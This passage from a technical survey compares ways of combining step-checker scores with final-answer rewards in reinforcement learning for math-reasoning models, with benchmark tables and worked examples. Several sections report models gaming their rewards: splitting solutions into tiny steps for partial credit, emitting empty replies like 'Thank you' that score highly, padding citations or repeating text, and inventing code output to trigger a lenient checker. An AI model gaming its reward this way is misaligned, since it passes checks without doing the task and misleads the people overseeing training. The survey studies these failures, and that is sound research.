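| Model | GRPO | GRPO without division by the standard deviation | Weighted sum | RTS | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (instruction-tuned) | 42.9% | 43.3% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

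VPPO gains between 1.0 and 1.5 points over GRPO without the division, which is the fairest baseline because VPPO omits the division too. For the 8B model, about three quarters of the gain comes from one of the eight benchmarks, the February 2025 HMMT competition, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 12.9%.

RTS, an earlier rule, also gives every correct rollout a reward of 1. It grades a wrong rollout by the share of its steps that come before the first error, then gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. With Liu and colleagues' constants, a wrong rollout's reward is at most about 0.00005, so the grading matters mainly in groups where every attempt fails and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. RTS protects a correct rollout with a rejected step as fully as VPPO does, yet it scored below GRPO on both base models. VPPO's lead over RTS must therefore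 come from how the two rules treat wrong rollouts or from VPPO's omission of the division.

The model also learned to exploit the partial credit. It numbers its own steps, and when VPPO credited everything before the first error, it began breaking its work into many tiny steps. One solution to a short problem about composing two functions ran to 26 steps. Liu and colleagues then withheld credit from the last stretch before the error, for as many tokens as the problem statement contains. With that change, the model solved the same problem in four steps, and the 4B base model's average accuracy rose from 34.4% to 35.4%. Accuracy varied little when the credit was between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.9, a failed rollout with a good beginning earned nearly as much credit as a success, and accuracy fell to 33.0%, below GRPO's.

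Liu and colleagues also prove that VPPO can learn much faster than training with final-answer rewards in an idealised setting. The model makes H choices in a row, each between two options, and only one sequence of choices is correct. The number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 2^H/H with final-answer rewards, but roughly in proportion to H with VPPO. Because the proof assumes a perfect checker and a single correct sequence, no correct rollout can contain a rejected step. The proof therefore supports the credit for failed rollouts but is not evidence for or against the override.

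### Consulting the checker only when every attempt fails

VeriGate, the method from Agrawal and colleagues, restricts the checker further. It is identical to GRPO unless every answer in the group is wrong. The step checker then scores the rollouts and, as in the step-scored version of GRPO, each step gets the sum of its own score and those of all later steps:

cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + rᵢ,S

Here rᵢⱼ is the score of step j in rollout i, and S is the rollout's last step. The advantage is this sum minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

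The example group has two right answers, so VeriGate gives the contested rollout +1 and both failures −1 on every step. The late error gets no credit for its three valid steps. If the model had produced only the two failures, the late error's sums would be 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the early error's would all be 0. The late error's steps would have advantages of +2.35, +1.37, +0.39, −0.59 and −0.59, and every step of the early error would have −0.59. GRPO would give all ten steps an advantage of zero.

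Groups in which every attempt fails are common enough for the checker to matter. Agrawal and colleagues trained two models. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO through the data.

Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These figures average the relative gains on each benchmark, so a rise from two solved AIME problems to three counts as a 50% gain. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the small model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that uses no step scores, was the best outcome-only method with the small model, reaching 26.6%, which is 1.2 points below VeriGate.

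When Agrawal and colleagues removed the restriction and let step scores determine every update, the small model's average fell to 21.7%, well below plain GRPO. A cruder method, which multiplies all of a rollout's step scores into one reward, averaged 10.0% without the restriction and 26.7% with it. These large effects make a good case for relying on the final check wherever it can separate the rollouts. They don't show how much of the drop came from penalising correct rollouts, because removing the restriction also meant that the final check no longer applied to wrong ones. Penalising correct rollouts probably caused some of the drop, since Agrawal and colleagues found many correct solutions with low step scores on harder problem sets.

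### Lowering a correct rollout's bonus without penalising it

A less strict approach lets step scores affect correct rollouts, but only by changing how strongly training encourages them. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method named PROGRS. It adds a process bonus to the usual GRPO advantage:

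A = A_outcome + λ · S̃

For a correct rollout, S̃ is its process score S. For a wrong rollout, S̃ is S minus the mean score of all the wrong rollouts in the group (centring), so the bonuses of the wrong rollouts add up to zero.

PROGRS builds the process score from the checker's median estimate of the prefix success rate after each step. It averages these estimates over blocks of three steps and deducts from the score when the estimates within a block vary sharply. If the example's scores are treated as such estimates, the process scores are 1 for the clean rollout, 0.68 for the contested one, 0.5 for the late error and 0 for the early error. Centring subtracts the two failures' mean of 0.25 from their scores, leaving +0.25 and −0.25. With λ set to 0.5 for illustration, the final advantages are +1.50, +1.34, −0.88 and −1.13, in the same order.

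The rejection lowers the contested rollout's advantage by 0.16 but cannot make it negative, because process scores are never below zero. In a group where every answer is right, A_outcome is zero and each rollout's advantage is λ times its process score, so all of them are encouraged to some degree. As long as λ is below 2, a wrong rollout cannot have a higher advantage than a correct one. The standard deviation of a group of zeros and ones is at most 0.5, so the outcome advantages of right and wrong rollouts differ by at least 2, and the process bonuses can reduce that gap by no more than λ.

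Rezaei Ravari and colleagues centre the process scores of wrong rollouts, subtracting the average for the wrong rollouts in the group, because fluent but wrong solutions can score well. In their example, a model had to maximise (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution was well organised and had a process score of 0.736. The wrong rollouts in its group averaged 0.643, so centring reduced the score that counts towards its bonus to 0.093.

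PROGRS was used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on the hardest MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The model averaged 35.6% accuracy on six benchmarks. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only final answers, averaged 30.7% with eight rollouts and 31.5% with sixteen. The results were more mixed with a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS had the best score on MATH-500, at 81.5%, but scored 57.0% on the competition set AMC 2023, where an outcome-only baseline scored 66.0%.

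Part of the improvement may have little to do with the quality of the steps. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues centre only the wrong rollouts, which changes the expected update. They argue that centring leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces its noise, but this would be true if they subtracted the same constant from all rollouts. A constant bonus given only to wrong rollouts makes wrong answers more likely on average, and centring removes that effect. Correct rollouts keep their bonus, which makes right answers more likely. Even a checker that scored every step the same would therefore strengthen the final-answer signal.

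TASPO (*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, 2026), a method for agents that take many actions in a row, avoids this side effect. It multiplies the rollout's GRPO advantage by a separate weight for each turn. The weights are all positive and average one within the rollout. If the contested rollout's weights were 1.1 for its accepted steps and 0.6 for the rejected one, its advantages would be +1.1 and +0.6. A rejection can weaken the encouragement for a step but cannot reverse it, and the rollout's average advantage stays at +1.

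One of four reward designs in *ScalePRM* (2025) sets the advantage of a rejected step in a successful solution to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages that step. It does the same for accepted steps in failed solutions. But ScalePRM is meant for training without known answers, so the checker's own overall verdict determines which solutions count as successful. If the checker misjudges the whole solution, no independent final check can correct the error.

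### Weighted sums

The most common way to combine the two signals is also the weakest protection. A weighted sum gives each rollout the reward

R = λS + (1 − λ)O

where S is the process score, between 0 and 1, O is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the weight on the process score.

Whether this amounts to a partial override depends on λ. A correct rollout's reward is at least 1 − λ, reached when S = 0, and a wrong rollout's reward is at most λ, reached when S = 1. Every correct rollout therefore receives a higher reward than every wrong one exactly when λ < 1/2. At λ = 1/2 the two extremes tie, and above it a wrong rollout with good scores can receive a higher reward than a correct one with bad scores.

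Suppose that λ is 0.8 and S is the lowest step score in the rollout:

| Rollout | Process score S | Reward | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| Contested | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Late error | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Early error | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

The contested rollout gets a higher reward than both failures, but its reward is below the group mean of 0.3, so training discourages all of it, including the four steps that the checker accepted. How a trainer combines the step scores can matter as much as the weight. If it uses the average step score instead of the lowest, the contested rollout has a process score of 0.8 and a reward of 0.84, which is above the new group mean of 0.58, so training encourages it.

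A weight below one half doesn't remove the problem. Take a group of G rollouts in which k are correct. One of the correct ones has a process score of 0, the other correct ones have 1, and all the wrong ones have 0. The contested rollout earns 1 − λ and the group mean is (k − λ)/G, so training discourages the contested rollout whenever

λ > (G − k)/(G − 1)

When two of four rollouts are correct, the limit is 2/3. When six of eight are correct, it is 2/7, or about 0.29, so a weight of 0.4 would guarantee the right ranking but still push the contested rollout down. The limit falls as the model gets better at a problem, reaching zero when every rollout is correct, at which point any positive weight pushes the contested rollout down.

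In that last case, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the problem worse. Every reward in the group has the form λS + (1 − λ). Subtracting the mean removes the constant 1 − λ, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor λ. If three rollouts are clean and one is contested, the contested one gets an advantage of −1.73 whether λ is 0.8 or 0.01. Rollout B, the only wrong answer among the four algebra solutions, received the same penalty from GRPO. Without the division, the penalty would be 0.75λ, which is small when λ is small.

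Liu and colleagues tested the weighted sum with λ = 0.8 and the average step score. It did worse than GRPO on all three models, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Agrawal and colleagues tried a related mixture, adding a multiple of the final-answer reward to the score of every step in every rollout. Raising the multiple from 0 to 1 did not consistently improve accuracy, and lowered it on some benchmarks.

Multiplying the process and outcome scores instead of adding them prevents good step scores from compensating for a wrong answer. *StructReward* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, counts its process term only when the answer is right. A wrong answer in the correct format receives 0.10. A correct answer receives 0.35 if none of its steps match the reference solution, and up to 1.21 if all of them match and the final step agrees with the stated answer. Every correct rollout therefore scores higher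 than every wrong one. But most of a correct rollout's reward depends on its steps, so one with poor step scores can easily fall below its group's mean. *HaPRL* (2026) multiplies the two scores directly, so a correct rollout with a process score of zero receives no more than a failed one.

### Step rewards with a few verified answers

Final answers can also serve as a small supplement to step rewards. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURE, a method that sums two advantages. One compares the rollout's final-answer reward with the average for the other rollouts in its group. The other comes from the step scores. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that step's score, and later steps get approximately zero.

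Cheng and colleagues used the worst step's score instead of the sum because summing encouraged the model to produce more of whatever scored well. With sums, training collapsed at about training step 25. In one of their examples, the model was on course to learn to plan a solution without carrying it out, because planning steps scored higher than attempts to solve the problem.

PURE does not guarantee that a correct answer overrides a rejection. Suppose accepted steps score +1 and rejected steps −1. The final-answer part of the contested rollout's score is 1 − 1/3 = +0.67, since one of the other three rollouts is correct. The rollout's first three steps also get −1 from the step scores, so their total is about −0.33, ignoring a small baseline. Training would discourage the rejected step and the two accepted steps before it, and encourage only the last two steps.

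In the main experiment, only about 800 of roughly 8,000 training problems had known answers. On the others, a correct answer could not protect a rollout at all. Even so, the mixture had the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks for each of three models:

| Model | Step rewards only | Final answers only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
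| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The largest gain depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC 2023, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.5% with the mixture and 60.0% with each of the other two methods. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, all three methods scored between 45.3% and 46.0%. The gains for the other two models are smaller but spread more evenly across benchmarks.

The verified answers seem to have helped mainly by keeping the model from exploiting the checker. Training on step rewards alone eventually failed in every run. In one, at about step 270, step rewards rose while accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", which the checker scored highly because it judged each step without information about whether the reply ended there. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. Verified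 answers could provide this benefit even if the checker never rejected a valid step.

Checking final answers did not prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards in the mixture, long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the final check at training step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. The step checker had not been trained on such repetition and failed to reject it. Giving these solutions zero reward helped little, because the model began repeating itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

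### A small comparison of weights

Palandye and colleagues tested several weights directly. Besides training their half-billion-parameter model on steps alone and on answers alone, they used three weighted sums:

| Weight on steps (λ) | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0 (answers only) | 53.8% |

Of the three mixtures, only the one with λ = 0.1 guarantees that a correct rollout ranks above a wrong one, and it gave the worst result, so ranking rollouts correctly is evidently not enough to make training work well. The mixture with λ = 0.9 also had the highest share of logically well-formed solutions in the 45-question sample, at 60%.

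These results probably overstate what a learned step checker would achieve, because the step reward used a reference solution to every problem. The last calculation in a GSM8K reference usually gives the answer, so even training on steps alone partly rewarded right answers. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the dip at λ = 0.1 may be chance.

### Whether rescued steps explain the gains

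Comparing VPPO or VeriGate with GRPO cannot show whether overriding rejections helps. Both methods ignore rejections in correct rollouts, and GRPO has no checker to reject steps, so if either method beats GRPO, its step scores can only have helped through the failed rollouts. Measuring the value of the override would require comparing VPPO, for instance, with a version that treats failed rollouts identically but also penalises rejected steps in correct ones. Liu and colleagues varied the size of the credit, the length of the credited beginning and the normalisation, but never ran the checker on correct rollouts.

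Some experiments show that better use of failures can produce large gains without any rescued steps. Agrawal and colleagues trained only on 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt by the 1.5B model had failed, even after one pass of GRPO, so there were hardly any correct rollouts to rescue. VeriGate reached an average accuracy of 24.7% when trained on these problems, compared with 14.9% for GRPO. GRPO trained on the whole dataset reached about the same accuracy as VeriGate.

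The PROGRS results support the same conclusion. Centring affects only wrong rollouts, and removing it lowered average accuracy from 35.6% to 32.2%. That drop is about 3.5 of the 4.9 points by which PROGRS beat DAPO with the same number of rollouts.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also come closest to testing the treatment of correct rollouts. They say performance fell in preliminary experiments when they centred the scores of correct rollouts too, which would penalise those with below-average scores, but they give no figures. In a fuller comparison with four rollouts per problem, a version that subtracted one mean from the scores of the whole group averaged 29.2%, against 34.4% for PROGRS. Because this version changes the bonuses of correct and wrong rollouts together, the comparison can't separate the two effects. They also say PROGRS scored best on all six benchmarks in this comparison, but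 the group-wide version did better on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) comes closest to a direct ablation. Its method, TP-GRPO, scores reasoning differently in correct and incorrect solutions. One variant used step rewards only from correct solutions, and another used them only from incorrect ones. Both improved accuracy. The first did better on AIME 2024, and the second did better on AIME 2025, where the starting model's accuracy was only 22.5%. The paper suggests that failures are more useful to learn from when a model still fails most of the time.

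This result is some evidence against a full override, because step scores from correct solutions were also useful. But the ablation does not separate the effect of rewarding good steps in those solutions from the effect of penalising bad ones. Both variants also discarded more solutions than the complete method and trained for fewer steps.

An experiment that isolated the override would still need labels showing whether each rescued step was valid, because a change in average accuracy might not separate the benefit of rescuing valid steps from the harm of rescuing flawed ones.

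## What is lost when flawed steps are rewarded

An override protects sound solutions from mistaken rejections, but it also gives full reward to flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Such solutions may be common on hard problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues tested two models trained on final answers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 competition problems. The models answered 117 correctly, but mathematics graduate students found sound reasoning behind only 58 of those answers. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had a sound solution. Guo and colleagues did not grade the models from before reinforcement learning, so the figures don't show that training caused the flaws.

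*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on reward errors, points out that if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Under that definition, an override makes every such solution a false positive. Letting rejections stand avoids some of these errors but makes every wrongful rejection a false negative.

The table below shows four rules a trainer can use to act on a rejection, applied to the contested rollout from the earlier group of four. That rollout has the right answer but a rejected third step. The other three rollouts are one clean solution and two wrong ones.

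| Rule | Advantage of the accepted steps | Advantage of the rejected step |
|---|---|---|
| Final check only | +1 | +1 |
| Drop the rollout | none | none |
| Penalise the rejected step by 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Reward only solutions whose steps all pass | −0.58 | −0.58 |

### Dropping the rollout

PROF, the filter from Ye and colleagues, is the mildest approach. It samples more rollouts than it needs and is designed to keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It ranks the right answers by average step score, with a deduction for solutions that have only one step or too many, and drops the lowest. The PROF-POS version keeps a random sample of the wrong answers, and the PROF-BOTH version keeps those with the lowest step scores.

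A step-level rejection doesn't always remove a rollout. When PROF keeps 8 of 16 rollouts, it drops correct ones only if there are more than four. A single lucky success on a hard problem therefore stays in the update and still gets a large advantage.

Ye and colleagues compared PROF with GRPO and with a weighted sum of step scores and final-answer rewards. These are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks:

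| Model | GRPO | Weighted sum | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

PROF-POS beat GRPO on all three models, while PROF-BOTH fell slightly below it on Llama. The weighted sum did worst throughout. Models trained on it learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised their average step score.

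PROF also provides the comparison that VPPO and VeriGate lack, because it changes how training treats correct rollouts. PROF-POS differs from random dropping only in which right answers it keeps, and random dropping barely improved on GRPO. Ye and colleagues also tried the filter with RAFT++, which trains only on right answers, so any gain must come from which of them the filter keeps. RAFT++ averaged 37.75% with eight samples per problem and 39.29% when PROF cut the eight to four. Some of that gain may still reflect the deduction for very short or very long solutions, which has little to do with validity.

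The effect on reasoning quality was smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of the correct test solutions from the GRPO model and 6% of those from the PROF model. Before training, the rate was about 26%, though possibly on different problems. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come with ordinary final-answer training, which fully rewards flawed solutions that reach the correct answer. This is some evidence against the view that such rewards entrench bad reasoning, at least on problems where sound reasoning is the most reliable way to the answer.

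### Penalising the rejected step

TP-GRPO, the method from *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, keeps the correct rollout and lowers the advantage of the rejected part. Its checker looks for a statement in the solution that an earlier step was wrong, often marked by a word such as "wait". It then finds the step that caused the mistake and judges the steps in between. The method groups consecutive steps with the same verdict into "thoughts". It treats the statement acknowledging the mistake as correct, so training does not discourage the model from catching its own errors.

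In a correct solution, an accepted thought keeps its advantage from the final check alone. A rejected thought gets that advantage minus α times the group's accuracy, where α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 1 and two of four rollouts are correct, the rejected thought gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, as in the table. With the same α and eight rollouts, training starts to discourage rejected thoughts once six rollouts are correct. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, and the penalty lowers that only to +2.52 for a rejected thought.

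The checker mainly has to understand the solution's comments on its own steps, so it doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. Replacing Qwen3-32B with the much smaller Qwen3-4B as the checker lowered average accuracy only from 51.6% to 51.3%. A valid but unusual step is also fairly safe, because the checker should reject it only if the model later retracts it. But TP-GRPO catches only mistakes that the model retracts. Rollout C in the first example, whose two sign errors cancelled, would keep its full reward because neither error is retracted.

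The main comparison was between TP-GRPO and GRPO on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, TP-GRPO averaged 50.1% across five benchmarks after 140 training steps, while GRPO averaged 49.6% after 850. On the 7-billion-parameter model, TP-GRPO averaged 67.2% after 214 steps and GRPO averaged 65.3% after 400. These step counts overstate the saving in computation, because TP-GRPO also has to run the checker and discards sampled solutions that receive no step rewards. The researchers chose the 140-step version partly because of its benchmark results, so the half-point lead on the smaller model is weak evidence that TP-GRPO improves accuracy.

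The variant described earlier, which uses step rewards only from correct solutions, nearly isolates the effect of the penalty, because accepted thoughts in correct solutions gain nothing. Accuracy rose from 28.8% to 32.0% on AIME 2024 but hardly changed on AIME 2025. Part of the rise may be due to the variant's different selection of solutions.

### Rewarding only fully valid solutions

The strictest rule gives no reward for a right answer unless every step passes. In a GRPO group, the contested rollout then gets the same negative advantage as the two wrong ones. If it is the only correct rollout, all rewards are zero and its correct answer has no effect on training.

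Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this rule in a setting where steps could be checked exactly. They trained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic word problems. A program generated each problem from a graph of which quantities depend on which others, and a parser compared the model's steps with that graph. The models first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained with GRPO on problems with 11 to 14. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, adding step verification to the reward raised first-attempt success by 4–5% over final-answer rewards. Both the strict rule and a mixture with 80% of the weight on the steps did well.

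To count as a success in that study, a solution also had to match the graph at every step. The final-answer models were therefore tested against a stricter standard than they were trained on, so the improvement may partly reflect steps that match the graph better rather than more correct answers. A valid solution that uses different steps could also fail, because solutions are compared with only one reference graph.

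*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model as the checker, gives a simple example of a correct answer reached by a flawed step. A solution finds the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for its circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π, which happens to be the right area. Humans checked responses to 2,500 science and engineering questions, and about 17% of the responses had a correct answer but a flawed derivation.

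Wang and colleagues trained two base models for 300 steps with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The baseline rewarded solutions whose final answer GPT-OSS-120B judged correct, and the strict version also required it to judge the derivation sound. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 37.12% with the baseline to 41.70% with the strict version for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 43.15% to 47.07% for Qwen3-14B-Base. The smaller model improved on every benchmark, with its largest gain on AIME 2024, from 21.0% to 29.6%. The larger one improved on six but fell from 41.3% to 31.6% on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines.

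These are the largest gains in favour of letting rejections stand, and the checker was far from perfect. A benchmark also called PRIME contains 2,530 solutions that experts labelled for both answer and derivation. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right verdict on only 45.9% of its lucky guesses. That probably understates the model's usual ability, because Wang and colleagues had selected solutions on which it gave conflicting verdicts across eight attempts.

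Wang and colleagues also trained models with five checkers and found that checkers with higher overall accuracy on PRIME produced better models. The correlation was strong (R² above 0.92) but rests on only five checkers. The more accurate checkers also judged final answers better, so the correlation doesn't show how much detecting bad derivations contributed. Wang and colleagues kept a problem in PRIME only if at least one of three leading models had reproduced its reference answer, so the benchmark favours problems that such models can already answer.

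### Training with an exact step score

In all the real mathematics experiments, the judges of reasoning quality could be wrong. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues avoided this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) by choosing a task where a program can compute an explanation's true quality.

The task uses rule lists that allow or block an action by a software agent. Ten features, such as the requested tool and the user's role, describe each of the 124,416 possible situations. The model states the decision and cites the features that explain it. A set of features is sufficient if their values fix the decision regardless of the other features, and it is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A program finds every such reason.

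The exact reward starts from F₁, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and deducts for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers. Suppose three features form the only minimal reason. An explanation citing just those three scores 1. One citing those three and five others has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.55.

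Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this reward in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each version. The true score started at 0.731. The table shows the score on 96 test cases after training, with two figures where they ran training twice.

| Checker used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses an outdated rule list | 0.875, 0.840 |
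| Language model reads the citations | 0.865 |
| Cannot distinguish some related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |

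The checker that tested only for sufficiency rewarded padding. Adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to cite more of them. In one case it cited eight features when three determined the outcome. In the first run, the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The recall-only checker had the same weakness and led to the same behaviour.

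Checking only the decision is the closest equivalent to a full override. The model almost always got the decision right, so nearly every group had equal rewards, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. VPPO and VeriGate would hardly have helped, since both use the step checker only on wrong answers.

This task is unusually unfavourable to an override because a bad explanation almost never leads to a wrong decision. In mathematics, bad steps often produce wrong answers, so a final-answer check indirectly penalises some bad reasoning. The experiment is a clear reason for caution on tasks where the answers are easy and the explanations matter, but its results don't show how much harm an override would do on competition problems.

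The checkers that misread features often also did serious harm, even though they usually scored explanations too low. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore don't rest their case on the final scores alone. They measured each checker's selection error s, the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, and the share u of training steps that provided a signal. Damage, the true score lost compared with exact training, was roughly

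damage ≈ β × s × u

with β at 1.81 for checkers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. Overly generous checkers thus did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking.

The damage from training on sufficiency was smaller in a second implementation, at 0.017 to 0.096 across ten runs, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. For the same misranking, generous checkers were still worse in the second implementation by a factor of 3.2, though the uncertainty range was 1.0 to 10.5.

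### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with GRPO. They randomly flipped between 0 and 50% of the rewards for right answers, wrong answers or both, and concluded that false negatives did more damage than false positives.

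Mitsuhashi and colleagues' fitted equations support this only weakly. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the equation predicts that accuracy would rise by 8.5 percentage points with 30% false positives alone and by 7.8 with 30% false negatives alone. These effects are nearly equal, and it is hard to believe that either kind of error helps that much. For the half-billion-parameter model, false positives look worse, lowering accuracy by 6.1 points compared with 2.1 for false negatives. The researchers ran each setting once and advise caution about individual results.

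A near tie is what theory predicts for random errors. *Checking the Checkers* gives the factor by which they shrink the training signal as

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate. Either kind of error reduces J equally, and learning still points in the right direction while J is positive.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make false negatives and false positives differ in effect even when their rates are equal. In large groups, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the observed rewards. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the gap is 2.5 without reward errors, about 1.4 with 30% false negatives, and about 2.0 with 30% false positives. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the last two figures swap. This may be why false negatives appear slightly more harmful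 in the stronger model's results, and false positives in the weaker model's.

The bigger difference from the exact-score experiment is that a model can't learn to trigger a random error. In that experiment, citing every feature reliably earned too much reward, whereas no way of writing a GSM8K solution made a random flip more likely. Errors in real checkers, however, tend to be repeatable, a point *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes about the test suites used to train coding models. A suite that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it every time, so the error does not average out.

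In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training models on decimal addition and subtraction. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final performance. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model began writing code and inventing the code's output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" only stopped further improvement, since the model could add the word and still do the arithmetic properly. Repeatable false negatives were much less harmful. A checker that rejected right answers containing a common formatting mark only delayed learning, because the model stopped using the mark.

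If a bad reasoning habit, such as guessing a general rule from small cases, reliably produces right answers, overriding step-level rejections will repeatedly mark flawed steps as correct. That is the best argument for letting rejections stand. It applies less to isolated accidents, such as sign errors that cancel, because a model can't easily learn to repeat them.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that one coding model reached a success rate of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker, while another reached 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter checker that accepted more wrong programs (false positives). The paper cautions that these single runs do not isolate the cause, and that its results do not show that false positives are inherently worse.

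### Steps the checker cannot follow

None of these experiments tests what happens when a checker rejects valid reasoning because it is unfamiliar. Zhang, Neubig and Yue had the graph underlying every problem, and Arunkumar and colleagues could compute every valid reason. Wang and colleagues used a checker much larger than the models it judged. TP-GRPO largely avoids the issue by relying on the model's own output to identify errors.

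In the PROF paper, Ye and colleagues used a step checker trained on solutions from Qwen models. When they added its scores directly to the reward, the two Qwen models scored 1.9 and 2.6 points lower than with GRPO, while Llama scored 7.9 points lower. The checker may have misjudged Llama's different way of writing solutions. Llama was also the weakest of the three after training, which may have made it easier to disrupt. Ye and colleagues warn that a biased checker could cause PROF to filter out valid but unusual solutions.

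A similar effect in subjects the checker handled less well seems unlikely to explain the fall on SuperGPQA, because the 8-billion-parameter model improved on the same benchmark with the same checker.

Egashira and colleagues' results suggest how such a loss could go unnoticed. In their most extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and its accuracy recovered after a delay, so average accuracy did not reveal that training had eliminated a valid way of answering. If a step checker consistently rejected one valid method, a model could likewise switch to a method the checker accepts. Accuracy would suffer only on problems that need the rejected method. On those problems, the strict rule would give every correct solution zero reward, and the model would learn nothing. Egashira and colleagues note the same outcome for any domain in which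 a checker rejects everything.

Under the strict rule, the uneven checker from the earlier example would give sound solutions an average reward of 0.95 if they use familiar methods and 0.40 if they use unusual ones. Flawed solutions with right answers would also average 0.40, so training would discourage sound but unusual solutions as strongly as these flawed ones.

In the exact-score experiment, the checker with the outdated rule list comes closest to this situation, because it can mark down explanations that depend on the missing rule. It did no measurable harm on average. But removing the rule used in one of its audits changed only about 10% of decisions, so an average over all situations could hide harm in that 10%.

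A direct test would need some problems that a model can solve by at least two valid methods, and others that only one of those methods can solve. The experimenter would give the step checker examples of just one method. A proof assistant or an exact program would judge whether each step was valid, but its judgments would not affect the reward. Copies of the same model would then train under different rules for correct rollouts with rejected steps: full reward, removal from the update, a penalty on the step, or no reward. Failed rollouts would be treated the same way under every rule. In a further run, the checker should wrongly reject steps at the same average rate, but randomly across both methods, to separate the effect of its unfamiliarity with a method from that of ordinary error.

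A small version of this test could use the authorization task, because a decision can have several minimal sufficient reasons and a checker could recognise only some of them. The test would compare the share of correct solutions that are valid, how often the model still uses the unfamiliar method, and its accuracy on problems that require that method. If punishing rejected steps raised the share of valid solutions without reducing the method's use or accuracy on those problems, the case for letting rejections stand would extend to unconventional reasoning. If the share rose only because the model stopped using the method, average accuracy might still improve while the model lost the ability to solve problems that require it.

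## Judging a step by how often it leads to a correct answer

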